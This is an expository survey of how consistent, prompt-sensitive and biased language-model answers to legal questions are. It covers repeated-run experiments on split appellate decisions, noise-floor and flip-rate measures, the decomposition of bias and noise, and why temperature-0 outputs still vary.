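# Consistency, prompt sensitivity and hidden bias in language-model legal judgments

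## What a stable legal judgment is, and why law needs one

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a question. Lawyers use them for research and drafting, companies build legal products on them, and some researchers have proposed using them to help judges or to resolve disputes directly. In each of these uses, someone asks a model a legal question and gets a conclusion, such as that a contract is binding or a search was unlawful. The judgment is stable if the model reaches the same conclusion each time it is asked the same question, on the same facts and under the same law. Experiments have found that model judgments are often unstable. Some of the changes are random, but others favor one kind of party, which a reader can't detect from a single answer.

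In Colorado, for example, a state statute barred the release of names and addresses from certain criminal justice records to anyone who meant to use them for direct solicitation. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme had been using the records to send advertising to people facing traffic and alcohol charges. They refused to sign a statement promising not to solicit, lost their access, and sued under the First and Fourteenth Amendments. The state argued that the Constitution does not oblige it to hand over data for commercial use, and that people who have only been charged deserve some privacy. The plaintiffs pointed to the long tradition of open criminal proceedings and to precedents protecting commercial speech. The question is which side should win.

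Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three leading models of 2024 this question 20 times each, in identical words. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 in 11, and Gemini 1.5 gave each answer 10 times. They chose the case as an illustration because all three models did badly on it, so it is far from typical. It is a real case with the names changed and, like every question in their collection, comes from a federal appeals decision in which one judge dissented. A hard case is a question on which competent lawyers or judges disagree, and a split decision is a convenient sign of one.

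Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed nothing between runs. The Colorado question could also be changed in four ways that leave the law and the material facts the same and have no bearing on whether the statute is constitutional. The user could ask whether the statute "should be struck down" instead of which party "should prevail", put the plaintiffs' arguments before the state's, change Matthew Green's name to Maria Green, or mention working for the state or for the recovery programme.

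### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It predicts how likely each token is given the text around it, as Mik (2024) explains for legal readers in *Caveat Lector*. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Engineers call it sampling when the software picks the token by a weighted random draw.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws the next word. In effect the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose at some point in the Colorado analysis the next word is "necessary" with probability 60% and "excessive" with probability 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 69% and 31%, and at 2 roughly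 55% and 45%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier word approaches 100%, and a setting of exactly 0 tells the software to pick the top candidate every time. That should produce the same text on every run, but sometimes the text still varies, as it did in the Colorado runs, all sixty of which used temperature 0. The cause is probably the hardware and the way companies serve their models. Some models don't let users set the temperature. OpenAI's o1, a model of the same period that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, had its temperature fixed at 1.

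The probabilities depend on the context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the operator's instructions, the question, any earlier conversation, and whatever the model has already written in its reply. The model's own earlier text matters a good deal in law because the verdict usually comes at the end of a long analysis. An early sentence about the privacy of people awaiting trial makes further sentences about privacy more likely, and by the last paragraph the conclusion may be close to settled. In the Colorado case, an important question was whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. In their analysis, the models treated the restriction as going no further than necessary when they upheld the statute, and as going too far when they found for the plaintiffs.

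A model's verdict can therefore vary without anyone intending it. A lawyer who adds "I act for the state" changes the context, and with it the probability of every word that follows. Whether this changes the verdict depends on patterns the model learned in training, and no programmer need have written a rule in favour of states. Mik goes further and argues that models cannot understand or reason about law at all. That claim is much more contestable, and the explanation of variation does not depend on it, because a system that reasons well but writes by sampling can still reach different verdicts on a close question.

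### Consistency, correctness and impartiality

People who call a model "unreliable" may mean that it is inconsistent, incorrect or biased. A model is consistent if its answers agree with each other when they should, correct if they agree with the law, and impartial if they do not depend on who the parties are, or who is asking, in ways the law treats as irrelevant. A model can have one of these qualities and lack the others.

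A good legal judge, human or machine, changes a judgment when relevant details change, but not when only irrelevant ones do. A low rate of change is therefore not enough, because a model that finds for the defendant in every case is perfectly consistent but useless. *Prompting from the bench (2025)* found similar behavior when it tested whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal language. On questions with two possible answers, some models returned the same judgment for most inputs, whatever the scenario. Most of the models in that study had received little post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, so the result may not carry over to current products. The study did include GPT-4, an older but extensively engineered model, and reports that even a model of that kind can lack robustness and match human judgments only loosely.

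The split-decision questions also show that a more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on about 11% of the 500 questions and GPT-4o on 43%. But when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme scored each answer against the party that had won in court, the two models were almost level, at 53% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o, barely better than guessing. The scores are a limited measure of correctness, since the "correct" answer here is only the view of two judges out of three.

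Impartiality and consistency can also occur without each other. James Shull, a Virginia judge, decided a difficult custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. A fair coin is impartial between the parents, but the outcome has no connection to the merits, and a second toss could just as easily have given the child to the other parent. The opposite failure is a model that recommends a shorter sentence for women than for men on every run. Repeating the question will never expose this bias, and each sentence may fall within the range that the statute allows, so that no single answer is wrong. The bias appears only when someone runs the same case again with the defendant's sex changed, which is known as a counterfactual test.

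### Why law wants like answers to like questions

The most familiar reason law needs stable judgments is that courts should treat like cases alike. If two recovery programmes ask for the same records in the same week under the same statute, and only one gets them, the other is entitled to an explanation of how the two requests differ, and it is not enough to say that the system gave a different result the second time.

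A second reason is notice, since people can follow the law only if they can find out what it requires. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, illustrates this with an absolute monarch who cares only for his own advantage. The monarch issues commands, promising rewards and threatening punishments, but he is forgetful and never checks who obeyed, so he regularly punishes the loyal and rewards the disobedient. He then reforms and starts keeping track, but becomes so careless in wording his orders that his subjects have no clear idea what he wants. He can't achieve his aims in either case. Fuller concludes that even a selfish ruler must restrain himself at least enough to connect his words with his actions before he has anything that deserves to be called law.

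The argument is useful here because it does not require the monarch's commands to be just. Fuller was replying to H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, who also recognised treating like cases alike as a form of justice in the administration of law. They disagreed about its importance. Fuller complained that Hart had set the point aside as having no special relevance to his enterprise, whereas Fuller thought it was part of what makes a legal order possible. On both views, officials could apply a cruel rule with perfect consistency, which is another reason to distinguish consistency from correctness.

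In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller turned the story into a chapter on eight ways of failing to make law. He discusses, among other requirements, that rules should be public, clear and reasonably constant through time, and that official action should match the declared rule. An unstable model mainly violates the last of these, because it applies the same statute differently on Monday and Tuesday. In a hard case, there may be no declared rule to match, but people still come to rely on how close cases were treated in the past. In a passage that DBx (2021) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Fuller says that government must also respect the justified expectations it creates by the way it handles situations that no announced rule controls.

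People also need stable legal judgments in order to plan. The recovery programme has to decide whether to print leaflets and hire staff on the assumption that it can write to people facing charges. Litigants settle when both sides can make a similar guess at what a court would do. A prediction that would have been reversed on a second attempt supports neither decision, and the person relying on it usually does not know this, because most people ask only once. These reasons for stability are strongest when a model decides cases or screens applications. They are weaker when a lawyer wants a model to suggest arguments she had not considered. Some variety may be welcome there, but stability matters once someone acts on the model's conclusion.

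### When more than one answer is defensible

Some legal questions may not have a single answer that a good model would always return. A standard classroom example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but sensible people can differ over whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car, because that depends on what they take the rule to be for. Mik holds that many legal questions have more than one answer, and quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasts law with tennis. An optical system can determine whether a serve touched the line, while legal decisions often fall in grey areas that call for judgment. How much freedom this leaves to officials is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Rule of Law* notes that some theorists think official discretion is incompatible with the rule of law, while others think it depends on how the discretion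 is framed and authorised.

Ronald Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978) is the best-known dissent from the grey-area view. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and both the community and the legislators are divided on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilege. Dworkin thinks the case may well still have a right answer. If the contract is valid, the judge has at least a presumptive duty to enforce it, and if it is invalid, a presumptive duty to refuse. Lawyers talk as though one of these duties must hold. Disagreement about which one holds does little to show that neither does, just as uncertainty about whether Richard III murdered the princes does not mean there is no fact of the matter. On Dworkin's account, a legal proposition is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case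 for it than for its opposite. The best justification is judged both by how well it fits existing decisions and by how good it is as political morality. He expects real ties to be extremely rare in a legal system as dense as the American or the British, but admits he has not ruled out an argument that would overturn this.

The disagreement changes what an eleven-to-nine split means. If Dworkin is right, at least nine of Claude's twenty answers to the Colorado question were probably wrong, even if nobody can show which ones. If the grey-area view is right, all twenty may have been permissible. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments or interests. This finding fits the grey-area view, but it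 is also compatible with Dworkin's, because he never denied that competent people can argue well for opposite sides.

A model's instability on a legal question may partly reflect uncertainty in the law, but most of it seems to come from the particular model. If instability tracked uncertainty in the law, different models should be unstable on the same questions, and the overlap was small. Correlations in stability between pairs of models ran from 0.12 to 0.18, and all three models were unstable together on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected if their instability were independent. Every question in the set was hard, which leaves less room for a correlation to show, so adding easy questions would probably raise it.

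A user who asks only once also can't see that the model's answers are split, because they get a single confident analysis. If the Colorado question really is close, the useful answer is that it is close, along with the considerations on each side and the issue that decides between them. A model could give that answer all twenty times it is asked.

### Proper and improper reasons for a different answer

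Courts frequently change their conclusions, and often should. A new material fact can change a conclusion. For example, evidence that the state sells the same Colorado records to other advertisers would weaken its claim to be protecting privacy. A better argument can also change the conclusion, such as one citing a controlling precedent that neither side had raised. So can a different jurisdiction. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left out federal cases that depend on state law because the fifty states have their own bodies of law, which sometimes diverge. The law itself may also change between one question and the next.

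A workable test of whether a change justifies a different result is whether a judge could cite it in an opinion as the reason. A judge could cite a controlling precedent that the plaintiffs have newly raised, but not the fact that the state's arguments came first, that the plaintiff is called Maria or that the person asking works for the recovery programme. If the same prompt is run again, there is no change to cite. An objection from the user also fails the test if it contains no fact or argument, however firmly the user puts it.

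The test must be applied with care, because the same edit can be harmless in one case and material in another. In the Colorado dispute, Matthew Green's first name is irrelevant, but changing his profession might matter because some of the precedents on which the plaintiffs relied concern advertising by lawyers in particular. The user's role can also matter, depending on the question. A lawyer for the state who asks for the best argument in the state's favour should get a different reply from someone who asks which side should win. If she asks which side should win, her employer should make no difference.

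It is harder still to say how surrounding rules should affect a judgment. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters (2026)* compares what models conclude about a rule on its own with what they conclude when the same rule sits in a longer list. Sometimes the conclusions should differ, because lawyers read provisions in light of the ones around them, and under the United States Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law. But where breaking any one applicable rule counts as breaking the set, checking the rules one by one should give the same verdict as checking them together. For all the models in the study, the verdicts often differed. This was almost always because the models judged conduct more leniently when the rule was part of a larger set, and the inconsistency grew with the size of the set. Interpreting rules in context would presumably make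 some stricter and others looser, so leniency that grows with the list looks much more like an effect of length.

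## How consistency is measured

The simplest test of consistency is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that return the most common answer. If a model finds for the plaintiffs in 14 of 20 runs and for the state in the other 6, its stability on that question is 70%. With only two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 runs gives a different answer from the rest.

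The percentage of unstable questions depends on how many times researchers ask each one. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of finding for the state each time it answers a particular question. Twenty independent runs will all favour the state with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the question will then look perfectly stable. Five runs would all favour the state 77% of the time, and 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. A count of unstable questions is therefore a minimum, and counts from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. In the split-decision experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions with stability just under 100%, while Claude 3.5 did not. More runs would probably have revealed more unstable questions, particularly for GPT-4o and Gemini.

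Stability scores for individual questions also come out too high when the question is close. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the side that comes up more often accounts for about 59% of the tosses on average, and in 5 tosses about 69%. In the same way, a model that decides at random can appear to lean one way.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

Other tests change a legally irrelevant detail in the input and measure the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the change alters who wins. If researchers give a model 100 cases, once with a male plaintiff and once with a female plaintiff, and the winner changes in 18 of them, the flip rate is 18%. This may be evidence that the plaintiff's sex affects the verdict.

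If a model's answers flip in 18% of cases after researchers change the prompt, the change may not be the cause. Let q be the probability of the model's more common answer to a given prompt. Two runs of that prompt disagree when one gives the common answer and the other gives the less common one. This can happen in either order, each with probability q(1−q), so the total is 2q(1−q). When q is 0.9, the total is 18%, so the model would produce the whole flip rate even if the researchers had changed nothing. Researchers need to subtract this noise floor from the flip rate before attributing any of it to the new prompt. The floor is about 2% when q is 0.99 but 42% when q is 0.7, so it matters most in hard cases.

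Researchers need to repeat both versions of a case to find the floor, which is how often runs of the same version disagree with each other. Suppose a model finds for the plaintiff 60% of the time when she is Maria and 90% of the time when he is Matthew. A Maria run and a Matthew run will disagree 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). If the researchers repeat only the Maria version, the floor is 48%, and changing the name seems to make the model more consistent. If they repeat both versions, the floors are 48% and 18%, which average 33%, and the remaining 9 points are a real effect of the name.

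With two possible answers, this corrected flip rate always equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3² = 0.09. A small corrected flip rate can therefore reflect a large effect. For example, a corrected rate of 1% corresponds to a 10-point change in a party's chance of winning, which is what a litigant would care about.

Some researchers try to remove the noise floor instead of measuring it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds informal language and other surface noise to text that models assess. The locally run models always take the most likely next token, so any changed verdict must come from the edit. A Llama model changed its verdict in about 12% of cases after informal or colloquial edits, and a GPT model in about 2% after each single type of edit. This approach does not work for the many commercial models that vary even at temperature 0, because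 a flip rate of 2% could come entirely from this variation.

### Agreement beyond chance, entropy and distance

Raw agreement flatters a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model finds for the government in 90% of cases under each of two wordings, and the verdicts match in 86% of cases. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those proportions would match in 82% of cases by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

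kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle many sets of verdicts with some answers missing. A model that finds for the defendant every time has 100% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Correcting for chance can be harsh when the law really does favour one side in most cases, so it makes sense to report both raw and corrected agreement.

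Entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that give each answer. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, a 14-to-6 split 0.88 bits, and unanimity 0. Entropy is most useful when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as when a court can affirm in part or a model can refuse to answer. A 14-3-3 split has the same stability as a 14-6 split, but its entropy is 1.18 bits.

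Stability and entropy each describe the answers to one prompt. To compare two prompts, researchers can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two sets of answers pooled in equal parts, minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. In the Maria and Matthew example, the pooled split is 75/25, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The separate entropies, 0.97 and 0.47 bits, average 0.72, so the divergence is about 0.09 bits. Like the uncorrected flip rate, the measured divergence is above zero in small samples even when changing the prompt has no effect.

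### Separating wording, order and chance

If a user rewords the Colorado question and also puts the state's arguments first, a different answer could come from the wording, the order or ordinary variation between runs. The best work on separating these influences comes from outside law. Developers often use one model to grade text that another has written, and call the grading model a judge. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, consider two such judges that each pick answer A half the time overall. One picks at random under every wording. The other always picks A under half the wordings and B under the rest. Someone who repeats a single prompt will see only the first judge's answers vary.

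Feng and colleagues separate the influences with a crossed design, in which they combine every wording with every order and run each combination several times. Applied to the Colorado question, the design might give these invented chances of a verdict for the plaintiffs:

| Wording | Plaintiffs' arguments first | State's arguments first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the statute be struck down? | 90% | 50% |
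| Which party should prevail? | 60% | 40% |

The plaintiffs win 60% of the time overall, so two runs drawn at random from the whole table disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Call noise, the disagreement between runs of the same prompt, accounts for 41 of those 48 points. This is the average of 2q(1−q) over the four cells, where q is the plaintiffs' win rate in each cell. Order accounts for 4.5 points. The plaintiffs win 75% of the time when their arguments come first and 45% when they come second, each 15 points from the overall average, and 2 × 0.15² is 0.045. By the same calculation, wording accounts for 2 points. The remaining half point comes from the interaction between order and wording, since order changes the plaintiffs' win rate by 40 points under the first wording and 20 under the second.

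A real experiment can only estimate the true percentages. With four runs per cell, two wordings that have exactly the same effect will usually show different shares, and a naive calculation counts the difference as an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues show that, for K wordings and R runs per cell, the naive figure is too high on average by (K−1)/(2KR) times the call noise. They remove the excess by measuring how often different runs of the same prompt agree. As a check, they made all the "wordings" identical, so that the true wording effect was zero, and ran each combination twice. The naive method gave a wording effect of 0.041, and the corrected one gave −0.005.

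The correction revealed an effect of temperature on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model tested on 40 items with 48 wordings each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut call noise from 0.354 to 0.006, making the model almost perfectly repeatable, but its dependence on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054, nearly five times as much. The uncorrected figure was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not show this increase. Gemma 4, the other model in the experiment, showed smaller changes in the same directions.

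High stability at temperature 0 is weak evidence that a legal verdict would stay the same if the prompt were reworded. If a model favours the plaintiffs 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, then at a temperature near zero the first wording always produces a win for the plaintiffs and the second always a win for the state. Repeated runs of either prompt agree, but the wording decides the case. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) includes a simulated judge that always gives the same score for a given phrasing of its instructions. Its reliability is 1.000 when measured by repeating one prompt, but averages 0.865 when measured across three phrasings.

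Extended reasoning may also add call noise. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 reason before answering, its call noise rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on 32 items, and it also rose on 80 new items. Legal prompts often include instructions to analyze step by step, so repeated calls are probably even more important there.

### When subtracting the noise floor misleads

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applies the noise-floor correction more widely, to 25 model judges and 880 items. Each model judges an item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. In one pair of instructions, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate". The main score is the rate of agreement between the two wordings minus the rate of agreement between repeats of the same wording.

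Rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points on average in the three tasks with two possible answers, and by 18 points when the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Much of that gap came from the finer scale. When the researchers merged the five ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7 points. For the same reason, answers will change more often in a legal test where the model gives a sentence in months than in one where it picks the winner, even if the model is no less consistent in substance.

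Subtracting a model's agreement across rewordings from its agreement across repeats understates the effect of rewording when the model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and again inside an agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. In the direct test of coherence, it gave the same answer on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of rewordings. In the harness, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The estimated effect of rewording fell from 21 points to 12, although the model had become less consistent on both measures. Noise moves the answers to both wordings closer to an even split, which shrinks the difference between them.

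For this reason, they do not interpret any result where repeat agreement is below 90%. If all cases were equally close, a model would need to give its usual answer about 95% of the time to reach that threshold. Many of the split-decision questions would fall below it. A legal study can't discard its hard cases, so it needs enough runs of each version to estimate how often each party wins. It should report those shares alongside the subtraction.

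The formulas in both studies apply to any task with a fixed set of verdicts, including legal disputes. The effect sizes may not carry over, because grading a short answer is quite different from weighing two sides' arguments over several hundred words. JudgeSense also includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies. Asking which side is right on a question that divides judges seems likely to produce more call noise than most grading tasks, but neither study tests this.

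### Bias and the kinds of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided errors in human judgment into bias and noise in their book *Noise* (2021). As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) explain in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors. The average squared error equals bias² + noise², and noise² equals level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, such as one being harsher than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases.

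Suppose the right sentences are 5 years for an assault and 3 for a fraud. Judge Adams gives 8 and 4, and Judge Brown gives 4 and 4. The errors are +3, +1, −1 and +1, so the bias is +1 year and the average squared error is 3. Adams averages 6 years and Brown 4, each one year from the overall mean of 5, so level noise² is 1. The gap between the judges also varies by case, from four years on the assault to zero on the fraud, and this variation makes pattern noise² 1. The average squared error is the sum of bias², level noise² and pattern noise² (3 = 1 + 1 + 1).

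Pattern noise can be lasting or temporary. A judge who is always severe on assault shows stable pattern noise, while one who is severe because of a bad mood shows occasion noise, a distinction that the *Los Angeles Review of Books*' review of *Noise* sets out. Each part has a rough counterpart in tests of models:

| Part of the error | Example in a human court | Test on a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
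| Bias | Judges as a group give women shorter sentences | Change only the defendant's sex and see which way the verdicts move |
| Level noise | One judge is harsher on average | Give several models or wordings the same cases and compare how often each finds for the state |
| Stable pattern noise | One judge is harsh on assault only | In the same set of runs, look for cases where a model or wording departs from its usual leaning |
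| Occasion noise | One judge decides differently on another day | Repeat the identical prompt |

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate level noise from a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each case. The average of each row is that judge's level, and the standard deviation of those averages is the level noise. *CyclicJudge* (2026) applies a similar calculation to model judges that score the same items, and subtracts the spread that random variation alone would create.

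The squared-error formula fits models imperfectly in hard cases because it needs a right answer, and there may not be one. Researchers can still measure noise, because they can measure disagreement without knowing who is correct. A counterfactual test does not need a right answer either. If a defendant's sex should make no difference, any systematic difference between the two versions of a case is an error, whatever the right sentence is. The bias this test detects is narrower than bias in the book's statistical sense, which *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes from social discrimination. A model that is too harsh on everyone is statistically biased but will pass the counterfactual test.

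The same effect can be bias in one setting and noise in another. If a company's product always puts the claimant's arguments first, a preference for the first party favours claimants every time. If users choose the order themselves, the preference favours different parties in different cases, which adds noise. A flip rate can't distinguish bias from noise, because ten changed verdicts in 100 cases might be five in each direction or ten in favour of the same party. A study should therefore also report the direction of the changes. Some questions need more specialised measures, such as persuadability, which tracks how far a verdict depends on who wrote the arguments, and the JudiFair metrics for unequal treatment of parties.

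### A checklist for a sound test

- Repeat every version of a case the same number of times, under the same settings and in the same software. Repeats of the original alone can give the wrong noise floor, and a floor from a direct test may not hold inside a legal product.
- Have lawyers check that the variants are equivalent. "Should the court affirm?" and "Should the appellant win?" call for opposite answers, and a careless script would count a consistent model as unstable. The team behind JudgeSense withdrew an earlier version partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers, and no independent reviewer has scored the new pairs for equivalence. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as minor edits but a full paraphrase as a new instrument. In law even a synonym can be risky, since "possession"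 and "ownership" are different things.
- Change the names in real cases, because the model has probably seen the published opinion in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had OpenAI's o1 replace the names of people and organisations, though not of states, countries or government agencies. A model might still recognise a famous case from its facts.
- Publish the results for each case as well as the average. An average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in opposite directions, and a 5% flip rate could mean a small risk in every case or a large one in a few. Refusals and unclear answers should appear as separate outcomes.
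- Name the exact model version and keep it fixed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used gpt-4o-2024-11-20, for example, because "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. In the JudgeSense harness tests, the general names for two Claude models led to a later generation than the one in the direct tests, so the researchers could not compare the results. Even a fixed name is only a partial safeguard, since a company can change the hardware or software behind it.

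## Asking the same question repeatedly

Most of what researchers know about run-to-run instability in legal judgments comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who knew of no earlier study of it in law. The models they tested date from 2024, and the companies have since released several newer generations, so the percentages don't describe the models a lawyer would use today.

### Building the questions

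The 13 federal Courts of Appeals sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions in which the panel split two to one. They dropped opinions under 10,000 characters, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and those over 50,000, which are hard to summarise briefly. About 13,000 decisions since 1950 meet their criteria, so anyone could use their published code to build a much larger set.

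OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions, turning each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, about 665 words on average. It was instructed to make the two sides' best arguments equally strong and not to hint at who had won. Each question ends by asking the model being tested to think step by step and decide which of two named parties should win.

Each model received each question 20 times, for a total of 10,000 calls per model. Besides setting the temperature to 0, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme fixed GPT-4o's random seed and set the other available controls to make the output as repeatable as possible. Because the replies were often long essays, they sent a second message asking the model to sum up which party should win, and counted that answer. This step may have added a little instability. Suttle and Lillis (2026), who later reused some of the questions in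 *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, noticed that a model occasionally named a winner who did not fit the reasoning it had just given.

### How often the verdict changed

| Model | Temperature | Questions asked | Unstable questions | Share, with 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 500 | 53 | 10.6% ± 2.7 |
| o1 | 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% ± 12 |
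| GPT-4o | 0 | 500 | 215 | 43.0% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 500 | 252 | 50.4% ± 4.4 |

One dissenting answer in 20 is enough to make a question unstable, so these shares are minimums.

The result for o1 is surprising because its temperature of 1 should make it less repeatable than GPT-4o at 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put the probability that o1 is the more stable of the two at 96%, which overstates their evidence. They calculated that a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two models were equally unstable, which is not the same as a 4% chance that they are. The result is still some evidence that o1 is more stable. Perhaps its longer reasoning leads it to the same conclusion more often, or perhaps OpenAI divides o1's work among its machines in a way that varies less. Nobody outside the company can test either idea. In grading experiments by Feng and colleagues, however,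 longer reasoning made Gemma 4 noisier.

Of the 24 questions that were unstable for all three of the main models, ten were criminal matters, which reflects these courts' large criminal caseload. The rest ranged from civil procedure and social security to bankruptcy, pensions and tribal jurisdiction. No area of law stands out as the source of the instability. Question length also explains little of the instability. Gemini was slightly less stable on longer questions (correlation −0.12), and the other two models showed no significant relationship.

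GPT-4o and Claude picked the same party 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Claude and Gemini 70%. But the models' stability scores were only weakly correlated, so knowing that Claude's answer to a question was stable would do little to help a lawyer predict whether GPT-4o's was likely to hold.

### The Colorado question in detail

The dispute over Colorado's criminal justice records, one of the 24, comes from *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. State of Colorado*, which the Tenth Circuit decided in 1994. The text of the question shows how a model can decide for either side without making a mistake.

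The paragraph for the state relies on the Supreme Court case *Houchins v. KQED* for the point that the Constitution does not guarantee wholesale access to government information. The paragraphs for the plaintiffs cite *Press-Enterprise* and *Globe Newspaper*, which support openness in criminal proceedings, and *Shapero* and *Zauderer*, which protect commercial speech, including advertising by lawyers. These precedents do not contradict each other. *Houchins* helps the state if the dispute is mainly about access to government files, but the plaintiffs have the better cases if it is mainly about advertising.

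A model that treats it as an advertising case has to apply a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which the restriction must be "no more extensive than is necessary to serve the state interest". The question does not cite that case, so the model has to rely on its training for the test. The statute can look narrow because it blocks only people who intend to solicit, or too broad because it stops truthful letters to people who may need a lawyer quickly. The facts do not settle the matter, since the parties disagreed about whether local news sources already carried the same information. If the news sources did, the statute would do little to protect anyone's privacy.

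The models' verdicts followed their answers on necessity, which fits the legal expert's finding that opposed answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. However, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme relied on one expert and do not report how many pairs of answers the expert read. Even if every answer is sound, someone still has to investigate each one, as Mik points out. Human lawyers would be of limited help in choosing between the answers, because they might disagree too.

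### What the design can't settle

o1's summaries could have distorted the results in either direction. If a summary makes one side sound better than it did in court, every model reads the same slanted text and will tend to give the same answer each time. The models would then look more stable than they are. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest such a slant as one reason why the models agree with each other more than with the courts, the other being that companies train their models on similar legal texts. But o1 also had instructions to make the two sides equally strong. In following them it may have removed whatever advantage decided the real case, and left a closer question than the judges faced with full briefs and a full record. Lawyers could check by writing their own summaries for a sample of the cases.

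The comparison with the real outcomes is also less precise than the stated margins suggest. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%, each with a stated margin of about one point. Those margins treat the 10,000 calls as independent, although 20 calls about the same case are nearly one observation. With 500 cases the margin is nearer four points, which puts 50% inside the range or at its edge for all three models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to do slightly better than chance, because the winning side's arguments were probably a bit stronger and the decision itself moved the law in the winner's direction. Their data can't really show whether any of the three models did.

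The study's most important limit is its choice of cases. All 500 questions divided the judges who heard them, and there is no comparison group of unanimous decisions. The 43% for GPT-4o therefore does not measure how often it would change its answer on an easy question, such as whether a signed lease binds a tenant. That rate is probably much lower, but the study does not test it, and a question that is easy for judges may still be close for a particular model. Running the same code on unanimous decisions would be a simple way to find out.

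### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 the software always picks the likeliest next token, so the variation must come from the calculation of the probabilities. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 both times and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for every word.

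Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores can finish in an unpredictable order. The operations a model uses to produce text do not normally depend on that order. Engineers have often blamed it for varying answers, on the theory that the chip adds up the cores' results as they arrive, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) argues that this is mostly wrong. When the same two grids of numbers were multiplied 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

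He traces most of the variation to how many other people are using the service. A server processes requests from many users in batches. The software divides the additions among the cores according to the batch's size, so a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. In a simple demonstration, multiplying one row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A lawyer who sends the Colorado question at noon and again at midnight may therefore get different answers because the question was processed in different batches.

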